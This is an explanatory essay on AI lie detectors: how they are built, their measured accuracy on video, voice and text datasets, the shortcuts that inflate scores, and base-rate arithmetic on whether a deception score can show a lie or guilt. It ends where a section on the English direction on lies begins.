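# Should AI lie-detector results count as evidence of guilt?

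## What AI lie detectors produce and who uses them

An AI lie detector is software that learns from examples of true and false statements to judge whether a new statement is a lie. It may analyze a video of someone's face, a voice recording, a written statement, or readings of the pulse and eyes. It produces a deception score, which is a number or label for how likely the statement is to be a lie. Companies sell these tools to lawyers, employers and government agencies, and the Pentagon has asked Congress for money to add AI to the lie detector it already uses. Courts, employers and universities sometimes have to decide whether a person who denies doing wrong is guilty, and a tool that could tell honest denials from false ones would help them greatly.

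The older machine is the polygraph, which dates from the 1920s and records blood pressure, pulse, breathing and sweating. According to MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020), the examiner first asks questions to establish the person's normal readings, then watches for sudden spikes or drops when the questions turn to the crime. But innocent people often get nervous under questioning, and practised liars can suppress or fake the reaction. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) concluded that the polygraph distinguishes lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection. Most American courts refuse its results unless both parties agree to them.

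### How developers build a detector

Developers build AI lie detectors from statements they already know to be true or false. Janet Rothwell, who built an early face-reading detector called Silent Talker at Manchester Metropolitan University in the early 2000s, used a few dozen video clips of people answering the same questions honestly and dishonestly. The questions were about a staged theft, so the researchers knew who was lying. Michael Breyer, the founder of TruthOrLie.ai, had his company gather videos of known incidents of people lying, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Can Tell if You're Lying, App Marketed to Lawyers Contends* (2025). Both methods skew the sample, because volunteers in a staged theft have little to lose and videos of known lies leave out liars who were never caught.

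The developers then turn the recordings into measurements and train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. HDIAC's *Truth or Lie Spoken Features of Trusted and Mistrusted Speech* (2019), a webinar from a US defence information centre, describes a plan to automatically extract how people sound and which words they choose. The researchers also fed in gender, ethnicity, culture and personality, because they thought people differ in how they lie. Silent Talker tracks about 40 "channels" on the face and body, such as blink speed and head angle, and searches for relationships among them that the liars in the training clips shared. Those relationships are too complex for a person to follow. "We don't have a functioning model, and we don't need one," Jim O'Shea, one of the company's founders, told MIT Technology Review.

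Once trained, the classifier gives each new statement a score. Silent Talker plots the probability of deception second by second while a needle swings from green to red. TruthOrLie.ai shows up to four red bars and the word "lie". Some products instead report a "credibility score", which is the same sort of measure with the scale reversed. All of these scores measure how closely a person's behaviour resembles that of the liars in the training data. The software cannot determine whether that resemblance means the person is lying.

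To get from a number to a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a statement as a lie. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 200 statements, half of them lies, and flags everything that scores above 0.5. These counts are invented:

| | Flagged as a lie | Passed as true |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lies | 70 | 30 |
| 100 true statements | 20 | 80 |

Sensitivity is the share of lies that the detector flags, here 70%. Specificity is the share of true statements that it passes, here 80%. Each of the 20 true statements in the "flagged" column is a false positive, which puts a truthful person under suspicion. The detector is right about 150 of the 200 statements, for an overall accuracy of 75%.

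If the developer then raises the threshold to 0.8, the same software flags 45 of the lies and only 5 of the true statements. Sensitivity drops to 45%, specificity rises to 95%, and accuracy falls to 70%. Despite the lower accuracy, the detector now wrongly flags a quarter as many truthful people, which may be preferable if a flag can lead to someone losing their job. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show this tradeoff.

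An accuracy figure can also hide how often a detector fails to give an answer. In 2008 the Pentagon was preparing to issue US soldiers in Afghanistan with a handheld detector called PCASS, for use on local people such as Afghan recruits and interpreters. It rated the device 82 to 90% accurate. Schneier (2008), in *Pentagon May Issue Pocket Lie Detectors to Afghan Soldiers*, pointed out that the testers had excluded every inconclusive reading before calculating accuracy. If the invented detector above declined to answer on the 60 hardest statements, where it was right only half the time, its reported accuracy would rise from 75% on all 200 statements to about 86% on the remaining 140.

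### What the detectors read

The detectors closest to the polygraph measure the same bodily signals but change how they are collected and scored. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for contactless sensors that could pick up breathing, heart rate, blood pressure, skin conductivity and eye movement. DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes* reported that the office also wanted automated scoring in place of human scoring, and a dashboard to show evaluators the result. In 2023 it picked two firms to build prototypes. Presage Technologies says it can read heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and Altec Research's device tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity. Like the polygraph, these systems still infer lying from signs of physical arousal.

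In 2008 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed radar, thermal imaging, eye tracking and laser measurement of the heartbeat as contactless ways to detect deception. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Quest for Truth*, the group found most of these techniques unproven and none mature.

Eye-tracking detectors have since become commercial products. EyeDetect, from the Utah company Converus, films a person's eyes with high-speed infrared cameras while they answer questions, and scores tiny changes in their pupils and eye movements. Unlike a polygraph, it presents the questions on a screen and has no sensors to strap on.

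Face and voice detectors differ even more from the polygraph, where an examiner compares a person's reactions with their own reactions to other questions. Silent Talker instead compares a person with strangers, the liars in its training clips, so it is more likely to judge someone deceptive if they naturally blink or fidget the way those strangers did.

Popular faith in face reading comes largely from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that "micro-expressions", involuntary movements lasting a fraction of a second, reveal hidden emotion. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026) finds no compelling evidence that they work as Ekman described. Silent Talker's makers respond that they use their own set of small gestures rather than Ekman's. This does not address the objection of Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University, who told MIT Technology Review that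 software might read expressions better than people do and still not show whether anyone is deceptive.

Voice products descend from voice stress analysis, which JASON dismissed as useless. Clearspeed, which sells voice screening, says it measures "risk signals", not stress. In its sales material, the company criticizes the polygraph for ignoring differences between individuals, but its own method relies on "universal vocal characteristics".

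Text detectors look for patterns in wording rather than physical signs. Unlike a polygraph, they can therefore be used on an old email or witness statement without the person knowing. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, tried machine learning on speech patterns in simulated background-check interviews. In ASIS International's *Sweet Little Lies*, one of its researchers said that such tools can work in a controlled environment and deserve testing in the field.

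Multimodal language models, the newest candidates for AI lie detection, are general-purpose AI models that take in video, sound and text. A user can upload a recording and ask whether the speaker is lying. A developer can also train such a model further on labelled truths and lies, which makes it an AI lie detector like the others. Without that training, nobody has chosen the examples or set a threshold for judging that someone is lying, and the answer may change with the phrasing of the question.

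### Who uses them, and who only sells them

The largest current programme belongs to the Pentagon. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs background checks for the federal government, wants $30.3 million over five years for a project called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, reports that the agency is seeking $6.42 million in 2027 and between $5.65 million and $6.45 million a year from 2028 to 2031. The plan covers AI scoring, decision aids and "standoff sensing", which means taking bodily readings without attaching anything to the person. The agency intends to use the tools to vet staff and detect insider threats. As of late September 2026, Congress had not approved the money.

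How much AI the programme will contain is unclear. In *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, Sternstein (2026) reported on declassified slides showing that, as of July, the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. After questions from Defense News, the agency replied at the end of September that its current research excludes generative AI, large language models, facial coding, micro-expressions and vocal analysis, though it will monitor them. It did not address other models in the slides, which scan spoken and written language for "deceptive speech". The exclusions also do not rule out machine learning that scores pulse and breathing, which the budget request plainly envisages. The most likely outcome is a polygraph with better sensors and automatic scoring, with the more speculative inputs on hold.

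The Pentagon has tested EyeDetect, a lie detector that tracks eye movements. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* uses budget papers to trace the program to live testing at the Defense Intelligence Agency by 2022, with mixed results. The government then commissioned its own scoring algorithm from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and moved on to field trials with Texas A&M University. As of 2025, the directives that govern security clearances did not authorise using eye-movement scores as evidence in clearance decisions. When the Pentagon looked for the source of press leaks in 2026, it used polygraphs. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) reports that those tested included some of the highest-ranking officers in the US military.

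The known uses of AI lie detectors at borders and airports are trials. Researchers tested AVATAR, a University of Arizona kiosk that combined face, voice and body language, in US airports. The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, which in 2019 tested technology derived from Silent Talker on volunteers at borders in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. SPOT, a much bigger airport scheme, used people instead of software. The US government spent $900 million on it between 2007 and 2013, training officers to look for 94 signs, including micro-expressions. The Skeptic reports that the scheme led to racial profiling and that critics faulted the government for launching it without scientific validation.

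Among products for lawyers, TruthOrLie.ai has the clearest public record. It analyses video of depositions, the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial. Breyer says that internal testing puts it "constantly over 70%" accurate. His demonstration video includes the baseball player Alex Rodriguez denying in 2007 that he had used performance-enhancing drugs, with four red bars across the screen. Rodriguez admitted the drug use years later. The clip shows what the output looks like, but one known lie is almost no evidence of how often the tool is right. Bloomberg Government named two users. Jonathan Sherman, a lawyer, has tried the tool when preparing witnesses, and Ajit Bharwani uses it to evaluate job candidates but does not rely on it fully.

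Wexler.ai, a rival, compares a witness's answers with the case documents and points to possible contradictions, without judging whether the witness is lying. Unlike a deception score, these give a lawyer something to look up.

Other sellers promise more than Breyer does. The head of AC Global Risk claimed more than 97% accuracy from voice alone, but the experts whom The Intercept (2018) consulted about the company's public materials called its claims bogus or worse. AVATAR's makers, by contrast, claimed 60 to 70%. The Intercept (2023) reported that a member of Converus's advisory board said in 2020 that he did not use EyeDetect because the data came mostly from one laboratory and others had yet to replicate it.

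### Four positions on what a score may do

One answer is that a score should have no effect. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Pentagon Seeks $30.3 Million for AI-Enhanced Lie Detector* (2026) includes the views of three academics that support this answer. Sophie van der Zee of Erasmus University in Rotterdam says that there is "still no Pinocchio's nose", meaning no sign that reliably goes with lying. Law professor Kyri Kotsoglou calls the project a misguided attempt to reduce something complex to something tangible, and Marion Oswald, also a law professor, fears that officials will use new detectors as psychological props. If they are right, a precise-looking score with little evidence behind it is worse than no score, because people will act on it.

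Others would use a score only to guide an inquiry. In Breyer's description of his product, a four-bar rating on a witness's claim to barely know a board member prompts the lawyer to ask whether the two ever had lunch. The witness's answer then counts, not the rating. *Behavioral Assessment Software* (2025), an article in the magazine EP Wired, likewise presents such software as a complement to existing investigative methods. The line between guiding an inquiry and deciding its outcome is easy to blur, though. The company Deceptio.ai offered US agencies both "clearer leads" and "confident, defensible decision-making" in a single pitch, GovEvents' *See the Unsaid*.

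A bolder view treats a score as ordinary evidence, which a judge or panel weighs with everything else. The best argument for this view starts with how poorly people detect lies unaided. Bloomberg Government cites a study in which they caught lies 54% of the time, barely better than chance, yet judges and juries assess witnesses every day. If they may rely on judgments that weak, it seems strange to forbid a more accurate score with a known error rate.

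The last position is that a score can prove guilt by itself. People act on this position more often than they argue for it. In 2006, police in New Jersey accused Emmanuel Mervilus of a knifepoint robbery, and he offered to take a polygraph to clear himself. His mother died days before the test, and he failed it. The lieutenant who ran the test told the jury that he had never known a truthful person to show signs of deception. Mervilus received an 11-year prison sentence, and an appeals court later found that misplaced faith in the polygraph had swayed the jury.

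The "guide only" view is the one that most vendors and many cautious users profess. It rests on four premises:

1. A deception score carries some information about whether a statement is a lie.
2. That information is too weak to prove that the statement is a lie.
3. Even a proven lie does not establish that the person did the thing in question.
4. People who see a score can keep it in its place.

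If scores carry no information, they are useless even as a guide, and excluding them is right. If a detector could prove that someone lied, the case for admitting its results as evidence would be much stronger, although a lie doesn't prove guilt, since a man who lies about where he was on the night of a robbery may be hiding an affair. Better software could not ensure that scores are used only as a guide, because that depends on the people who read them. If seeing a red bar on a file influences every later judgement, scores will in practice decide the outcome even under a rule that they may only guide.

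## How accurate the detectors are, and why results do not carry over

Experiments can test whether a deception score carries any information. People judging without help correctly tell lies from truths 54% of the time, according to a 2006 review by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, and researchers still use that low figure as the benchmark. A detector that reaches 60% is better than the average person but still wrong about four statements in ten.

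### Scores on familiar recordings

Researchers train and test most video detectors on a few public collections of clips. The clips in DOLOS come from a British comedy show whose contestants tell true or made-up stories. In Bag of Lies, 35 volunteers describe pictures and decide for themselves when to lie. In MU3D, from Miami University, 80 volunteers talk about people they like and people they dislike, sometimes honestly and sometimes claiming the opposite of what they feel. Researchers know which clips are lies because of how each collection was made.

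Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepGPT*, adapted a multimodal language model to these clips. Their detector lists cues from the face and voice, reasons from them and gives a verdict. They split each collection into parts and tested the detector on each part in turn after training it on the others. It was right on 73.2% of DOLOS clips, 63.5% of Bag of Lies and 61.3% of MU3D. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *DeceptionX*, report 70.1%, 61.4% and 60.6% for a similar detector from the same research group.

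General-purpose models do worse without this training. When Zhang and colleagues gave the clips to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it scored 62.1% on DOLOS, 53.4% on Bag of Lies and 51.9% on MU3D. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored between 50% and 60% in the same tests. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the pictures without the sound and got scores four to seven points higher on the same three collections. The set-up affected the scores more than the choice between the two models did.

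Results for text are similar. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested four language models, among them Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 700 statements. The statements included hotel reviews, trial testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. The models were right in 54.6% of 39,200 judgements, almost exactly the human rate. For each judgement, the researchers briefed the model on one of seven theories of how liars behave. In half of the runs they also supplied passages from that theory's main texts, but this did not raise accuracy.

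The choice of theory changed how often the models labeled statements true, much as moving a detector's threshold would. They labeled 88% of the statements true under one theory and only 32% under another, while accuracy across all seven theories stayed between 51% and 59%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that such tools are "not ready for primetime" in forensic work. Stronger models have come out since, and some may do better.

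### New recordings and new countries

An employer or a court would use a detector on people and settings that its developers never filmed. Researchers simulate this by training a detector on some collections of clips and testing it on another. Huang and colleagues did this with each of their three collections in turn. DecepGPT's average accuracy was 66.0% when the training and test clips came from the same collections, but 60.1% when the test clips came from a new one. DeceptionX's fell from 64.0% to 57.0%, three points above an unaided person's.

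The best published result under these conditions is much higher. In *ThinkDeception*, Song, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on DOLOS and a collection called MDPE, starting with easy lies and moving on to harder ones. The model scored 71.2% on clips from American trials and 69.4% on clips from Box of Lies, a talk-show game in which a celebrity describes a hidden object, truthfully or not.

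| Detector | Average on familiar collections | Average on unfamiliar collections |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptionX, by Zhang and colleagues | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| DecepGPT, by Huang and colleagues | 66.0% | 60.1% |
| ThinkDeception, by Song and colleagues | 77.2% | 70.3% |

There are two reasons for caution about the bottom row. First, Song and colleagues state that they kept the trial and Box of Lies clips out of training, but they built their wider training set from all four collections and do not specify which part of it they used in the first stage. Second, 82% of the statements in Box of Lies were originally labelled as lies, so if Song and colleagues used those labels, a program that answered "lie" every time would have scored 13 points higher than theirs.

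A competition gives a more independent check, because the organisers set the rules and rerun the entries themselves. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 18 teams built detectors for unfamiliar recordings. The winner reached 71.4% accuracy. The second and third teams reached about 57%, with F1 scores of 8 and 11 out of 100. F1 combines the share of lies that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right, and a score that low usually means that the detector labelled nearly every clip as true. So only the winning team found something that carried over to the new recordings, and the runners-up were probably right mostly because many of the clips happened to be true.

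Accuracy also drops when a detector is tested on people from a different country than the one it was trained on. Huang and colleagues collected 1,695 short clips from the American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of *To Tell the Truth*, a show in which three contestants claim the same identity and two of them are lying. DecepGPT averaged 62.6% when they trained and tested it on the same country, and 57.7% when they trained it on one country and tested it on another, which they present as a small drop. Both averages are below the 67% that calling everyone a liar would score, since two-thirds of the contestants are lying. The study also has only 66 Vietnamese clips and 51 Bulgarian ones, too few to show much about how those two cultures differ.

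Detectors lose accuracy on new material because training rewards them for using any difference between the lies and the truths, including differences unrelated to lying. In *Semantics of Subterfuge*, Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb (2026) report that several of their models scored 100% on a set of real and fake book reviews. The real and fake reviews covered different books. The word "thriller" appeared only in the fakes and "Stephen" only in the genuine ones, so a model could separate them without learning anything about deceit. In video, a model might use the lighting, the camera or the kind of people who tend to appear in each group.

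### The courtroom clips

DecepGPT's most impressive score is 87.8%, on 121 clips of defendants and witnesses in real American cases. It is also the least trustworthy, because Huang and colleagues report it in an appendix without explaining how they divided the clips between training and testing. That division matters a great deal with this collection.

The 121 clips show only 56 people. Camara, Maul and colleagues (2022), in *Can lies be faked?*, discarded the clips where the speaker's face was hard to see, which left 110 clips of 51 people, with one person appearing in 21 of them. If some of a person's clips are in the training set and others in the test set, a detector can score well by recognising the person. The first detector for these clips, from 2015, had this weakness. According to *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023), its makers trained it on all the clips but one,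 tested it on that one, and repeated this for every clip. When the test clip showed the person with 21 clips, the detector had trained on the other 20. The detector scored between 60% and 75%.

Guessing from the speaker's sex alone is cruder and does about as well. Camara and colleagues found that 35% of the women's clips are truthful, compared with 79% of the men's. A program that answered "lie" for every woman and "true" for every man would therefore be right on 77 of the 110 clips, or 70%. Published detectors have reached more than 90% accuracy on this collection, and one reached 100%. Three human viewers averaged 56% on the same clips.

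The small number of clips also makes scores unstable. Samaradiwakara and colleagues worked from the transcripts and held back a tenth of them, about a dozen, for testing, so a single transcript could move a model's score by around eight points. Their F1 scores ranged from 14 to 85, depending on the model and the prompt. When they repeated the test on ten different splits of the data, one model's score fell from 78 to 61 and another's rose from 48 to 63. GPT-4o did best, averaging 78 when given four labelled examples with each transcript. That is a respectable result, but the examples came from the same small group of speakers.

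The labels are a deeper problem, because nobody independently recorded who was lying. Papers differ on where the labels come from. Zhu and colleagues describe guilty verdicts, acquittals and exonerations. Camara and colleagues write that the police verified the testimony, and *Unsupervised Audio-Visual Subspace Alignment for High-Stakes Deception Detection* (2021) mentions police testimony together with trial information. If the labels come from verdicts, then when a jury convicts someone who denied the crime, the training data labels the denial a lie.

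A detector trained on trial verdicts learns to predict verdicts. Many verdicts are right, so it may also learn something about lying. But juries decide cases partly on whether a witness seems believable, so the detector would also learn whatever made them doubt people, including truthful ones. A court that relied on its score would be relying partly on earlier juries' impressions. Juries do sometimes believe the wrong person. Camara and colleagues cite a count in which 53% of American exonerations between 1989 and 2012 involved deception.

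ThinkDeception scored 71.2% on these clips, lower than DecepGPT's 87.8%, but its result is more informative. If Song and colleagues did keep the clips out of training, their model could not have learned the speakers' faces or the imbalance between men and women from them, though the labels are still in doubt.

### Words, languages and cultures

A text detector avoids the problems of faces and lighting, but it has its own shortcuts. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspected that most earlier successes with text came from quirks in how researchers had collected it. One of the biggest is that lies in a data set are often factually false, so they designed a test to remove that quirk. Participants wrote short persuasive arguments about everyday claims, such as whether camels store fat or water in their humps, and reported what they believed.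 The researchers counted an argument as deceptive if its writer did not believe it, whether or not the claim was true.

In the first German version, participants reported their beliefs only after writing. People who argue for a claim sometimes talk themselves into it, so a second German version and an English one asked both before and after. The researchers then checked the features of language that psychologists associate with lying, such as fewer uses of "I", less detail and simpler sentences. In all three sets of texts, these features had almost no relationship with whether the writer was lying. Some of them were weakly related to lying in other English collections, but the useful features changed from one collection to the next.

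The detectors did no better. Several kinds of model that did well on older collections performed close to chance on the new one. Language models called most of the arguments truthful, and larger models had the same bias. When the researchers told them to reason step by step, the bias shifted towards calling arguments deceptive. In their explanations, the models often treated a correct fact or a personal opinion as a sign of honesty.

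This is a hard test for a detector, perhaps unfairly hard. A liar writing an essay about camels has little to hide and nothing to lose, whereas a suspect describing last Tuesday evening has to supply places, times and names. The study shows that a detector's high score on one kind of writing is very little evidence of how it will do on another, but it doesn't prove that lies can never be detected from text.

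Differences in language and culture would add errors for some groups of people. Velutharambath and colleagues review research in which liars from individualistic cultures used "I" and "me" less often, while liars from collectivist cultures used them more. A detector that learned the first pattern would misread people who follow the second. People speaking a second language may also give simpler, less detailed accounts, which look like a liar's even when they are true. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that treating signs of lying found among Western English speakers as universal risks systematic misclassification. A detector used in court could therefore have a higher false positive rate for non-native speakers than for native speakers.

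### Asking better questions

Some methods do better by changing what the examiner asks. The best known is the concealed information test, which the psychologist David Lykken developed in the 1950s. It uses polygraph sensors to look for signs of recognition instead of lying. In *The Polygraph*, a podcast debate from the British security research centre CREST, Aldert Vrij, a psychologist who is sceptical of most polygraph testing, calls it the best polygraph test available.

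Vrij explains the method with an example that Lykken used, the murder of O.J. Simpson's former wife Nicole. Simpson denied having been at the scene. An examiner could ask where her body lay and read out six possible places, such as the kitchen, the garden and the hallway. The murderer would know the right answer, and familiar information tends to produce a stronger bodily reaction. An innocent person has no reason to react more to that option than to the others, so the chance of reacting most strongly to it is one in six. Adding a second question, such as how she died, lowers the chance of doing so both times to 1 in 36, or just under 3%. A third question lowers the chance of doing so all three times to 1 in 216, or less than half a percent.

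These odds come from the design of the test, so they don't depend on how other people behaved in training videos. They hold only if an innocent person doesn't know the answer and finds all six options equally plausible.

The test is rarely usable because of that second condition. Investigators need several details that they are sure of, that the culprit would have noticed and remembered, and that no innocent suspect has learned. News reports and police questioning spread such details, and in a case as famous as Simpson's they would have reached almost everyone. The test also doesn't help when both sides agree about what happened and dispute only consent or intent, or in a general screening interview, where there is no particular incident whose details a person could recognise.

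Most polygraph examiners use a different method, which compares reactions to a question about the crime with reactions to a more general question, such as whether the person has ever hurt anyone. Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist who took the other side in the debate, cites an accuracy of 80 to 90% for tests about a single incident. Vrij objects that examiners quote the same range for vaguer tests, such as the repeated screening of sex offenders, where it doesn't apply. The polygraph's results therefore also fail to carry over, and AI scoring of the same questions would have the same problem because it wouldn't make them more specific.

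Interviewers can also ask for details that someone can check. One theory holds that honest people, who usually want to clear their names, volunteer verifiable details, while liars prefer details that nobody can verify. A related approach looks for the minor complications that occur in real events. When Markowitz and Levine gave their language models this second idea, accuracy reached 58.8%, the highest of the seven theories. The larger benefit of these interviews is that they produce leads. Levine's own theory holds that evidence and confessions are the two best ways to catch a lie, and neither requires reading a person's manner. In the research that Velutharambath and colleagues review, however, unexpected questions and requests for sketches gave inconsistent results with people from collectivist cultures.

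### Why the error rate in real cases is unknown

Volunteers in a laboratory usually lie because a researcher has invited them to. *Unsupervised Audio-Visual Subspace Alignment for High-Stakes Deception Detection* describes one dataset in which volunteers earned $20 if another player believed their lie and $10 if the player believed their truth. A suspect, by contrast, may lose a job or go to prison, and has often had weeks to prepare. Innocent suspects are often nervous too, so a detector that learned to link tension with lying would flag them. The polygraph has long had the same problem.

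Some psychologists argue that high stakes should make lies easier to detect, because guilt and fear show in the face and voice. Camara and colleagues found some evidence that detectors can carry over from games to trials. A network they trained on clips from the game show Box of Lies was more accurate on courtroom clips than on new clips from the show. The shortcut about men and women can't explain this, because men lied more in the game-show clips. But adding game-show clips to the courtroom training data made the detector worse at judging courtroom clips. With 110 trial clips and doubtful labels, neither result can settle the question.

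To measure the error rate directly, researchers would need many real denials and a way to find out which were false without relying on the detector or the verdict. Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, note that labelling real-world deception objectively is often impossible, so they tested 12 models on players of Werewolf, a party game whose rules reveal who is lying. GPT-4o, which could also answer "neutral", correctly labelled only about 28% of the statements that were definitely true or false. These results do not show how accurate the models would be with suspects.

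Confessions are the obvious substitute for proof of who lied, but they distort the sample. Suspects who fail a test face more pressure to confess, and when they do, the result is counted as correct. A guilty person who passes may never come under suspicion again, so the error goes uncounted. An innocent person who fails and keeps denying guilt may look like a stubborn liar.

The Simpson case shows how little a single result can prove. According to Grubin, Simpson took two polygraph tests of the common kind and failed them badly, which Grubin counts as a success for the method. Vrij is not surprised that he failed, because examiners who expect guilt tend to stress the crime questions, which makes failure more likely. The criminal jury acquitted Simpson, so under the labelling rule that Zhu and colleagues describe for the courtroom clips, his denial would count as true and the polygraph result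 as an error.

A sounder study would score suspects' denials when they were made, keep the scores from investigators, and later check them against cases that new evidence had resolved. But it would cover only those cases, so a detector's error rate would still be uncertain in cases with little other evidence, where a court would most want its help.

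## From a score to a lie, and from a lie to guilt

Even if a court knew a detector's error rate, it would still have to infer from the score that the person lied, and then from the lie that they did what they are accused of. Both inferences add considerable uncertainty, and simple arithmetic can show roughly how much.

### How far one result should move a suspicion

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a detector flags 80% of lies and 20% of true statements, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4 for lying. If it flags 80% of both, the ratio is 1 and a flag is not evidence of lying, even though the detector catches most lies.

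Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues built a text lie detector for an experiment on how people use such software, reported in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. Volunteers described a real plan of their own, such as a trip to Disney World, and then wrote about someone else's plan as if it were theirs. The detector flagged 206 of 255 false statements and 120 of 255 true ones, which gives a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 52.9%. Since it flagged 47.1% of true statements, the likelihood ratio for a flag is 80.8 divided by 47.1, or about 1.7.

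A flag multiplies the odds that someone is lying by the ratio, 1.7. A 50% suspicion means odds of 1 to 1, which a flag raises to 1.7 to 1, or 63%. A 10% suspicion means odds of 1 to 9, which a flag raises to 1.7 to 9, or only 16%.

The 10% case is easier to see as a head count. Suppose 1,000 people make a statement and 100 of them are lying:

| | Flagged as a lie | Passed as true |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people lying | 81 | 19 |
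| 900 people telling the truth | 424 | 476 |

The detector flags 505 people, of whom 81 (16%) lied. There are nine truthful people for every liar, so even a moderate error rate among the truthful produces more false flags than correct ones. Someone who hears that a detector "catches 81% of lies" may easily think a flagged person is 81% likely to be lying, but in this group the likelihood is 16%.

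A pass from this detector is more informative than a flag. Of the 495 people it passes, 19 lied, so a pass lowers the probability that someone lied from 10% to about 4%. On these figures, a pass helps an accused person more than a flag helps an accuser, although a fifth of the liars also pass.

Courts do not usually put a percentage on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but 95% can serve as an illustration. Moving a suspicion from 10% to 95% means moving the odds from 1:9 to 19:1, so a detector would have to be 171 times as likely to flag a lie as a true statement. If it still caught 81% of lies, it could flag only about one true statement in 210. The detector that von Schenk and colleagues built flags almost half of true statements.

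Running the test again does not solve this. Ten flags in a row would be enough if they were independent, but a truthful person who happens to write like the liars in the training data will do so every time, so the software would repeat its mistake.

The National Research Council's 2003 review of the polygraph considers a harsher case, in which ten of 10,000 government employees are spies and the test is more accurate than the council thought the polygraph could be. If the threshold is low enough to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, so only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. A spy is about five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee. That ratio is much better than the text detector's 1.7, but it is far too low to show that someone who fails is probably a spy when only one employee in a thousand is one.

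With a higher threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail. The ratio rises to about 51, but only two of the 41 people who fail are spies, and the other eight spies pass. The Council concluded that agencies should use a failed screening test, if at all, only to trigger a detailed investigation and never as the basis for action against an employee. It noted that doctors also screen with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, which polygraph examiners cannot do.

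The ratio determines how far to adjust a suspicion, but the starting point has to come from other evidence. A manager who suspects one of three people with keys to the safe starts near 33% for each, while a manager who runs the whole workforce through a detector starts close to zero for each employee. The same result therefore justifies more suspicion in the first case. The starting suspicion must also rest on something other than what the detector measures. If an interviewer suspected a man because he seemed tense, and the detector then flagged his tense voice, combining the two would count his tension twice.

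### What a lie reveals about guilt

Sometimes a lie directly implies guilt. A man who says "I did not take the money" is lying if he took it and telling the truth if he didn't, unless he misremembers or misunderstands the accusation. A flag on that denial therefore has the same likelihood ratio for guilt as for lying, 1.7, and raises a 30% probability of guilt to 42%.

Most of what a suspect says is something else. He says where he was, whom he knows, when he last saw the laptop. For statements like these, the value of a lie depends on how often guilty and innocent people would each tell it. Suppose that 90% of guilty suspects and 20% of innocent ones lie about an alibi. Those rates are assumptions for the sake of the arithmetic, and real ones would vary from case to case. Suppose also that 300 of 1,000 suspects are guilty:

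| | Lie about the alibi | Flagged by the text detector |
|---|---|---|
| 300 guilty suspects | 270 | 232 |
| 700 innocent suspects | 140 | 377 |
| Guilty share of the column | 66% | 38% |

The last column includes both lies the detector catches and true alibis it flags by mistake. Among the guilty, it flags 218 of the 270 liars and 14 of the 30 who tell the truth. Among the innocent, it flags 113 of the 140 liars and 264 of the 560 who tell the truth. A flag is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely for a guilty person as for an innocent one, and it raises the probability of guilt from 30% to 38%.

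The middle column shows a perfect detector, which would flag every lie and nothing else. A third of the people it flagged would still be innocent. Better software can raise the 38% towards 66%, but not above it under these assumptions.

That ceiling depends heavily on how often innocent suspects lie. If only 5% of them lied about their alibis, a proven lie would raise the suspicion from 30% to 89%. If 40% did, it would raise it only to 49%. A flag from the real detector would raise it to between 35% and 40% in either case, because the detector's own errors hide most of the difference. Drawing a conclusion from a lie therefore requires asking how many innocent people in the same position would have told it.

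Quite a few innocent people might lie when questioned. An employee who was asleep in the stockroom when the cash vanished may say he was at his desk because he is afraid of losing his job. A woman may give a false account of an evening to protect her brother. Others are afraid that nobody will believe the truth. In *Asad Bhatti v R* (2025), an English Court of Appeal case about explosives found in a man's storage unit, the defendant had told police that he had never made explosives, when he had made nitroglycerine. He said at trial that he had worried the police were trying to trap him. His lawyer argued that he might have lied because he was not a terrorist and expected nobody to believe it. The jury convicted him and the appeal failed, but a man with an innocent purpose could have told the same lie out of the same fear.

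A liar may also be hiding a lesser wrong. The judges in *Bhatti* discussed *Richens*, a 1994 appeal by a man who said provocation had driven him to kill, which would make the crime manslaughter rather than murder. He had hidden the killing and lied about it. Someone guilty of manslaughter would have the same reason to do this as a murderer, so the lies had a likelihood ratio of 1 and could not help a jury choose between the two.

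Guilty people may tell no lies. A burglar can truthfully say that he spent the evening at his sister's flat and leave out the hour when he went out. A bookkeeper who has persuaded herself that the firm owed her the money may sincerely deny stealing it. At his trial, Bhatti did not dispute having the chemicals, and the jury had to decide what he wanted them for. A perfect lie detector would have classified all his admissions as true, which would not have helped the jury decide his purpose.

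The arithmetic for alibis also favors the detector by assuming that it flags truthful innocent suspects as often as it flagged truthful volunteers writing about the weekend. The National Research Council found some evidence that truthful people whom others believe to be guilty can react to a polygraph as liars do. If a voice or face detector picks up the same reaction, it will flag innocent suspects more often than it flagged volunteers, and the ratio will fall below 1.4.

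### The English direction on lies

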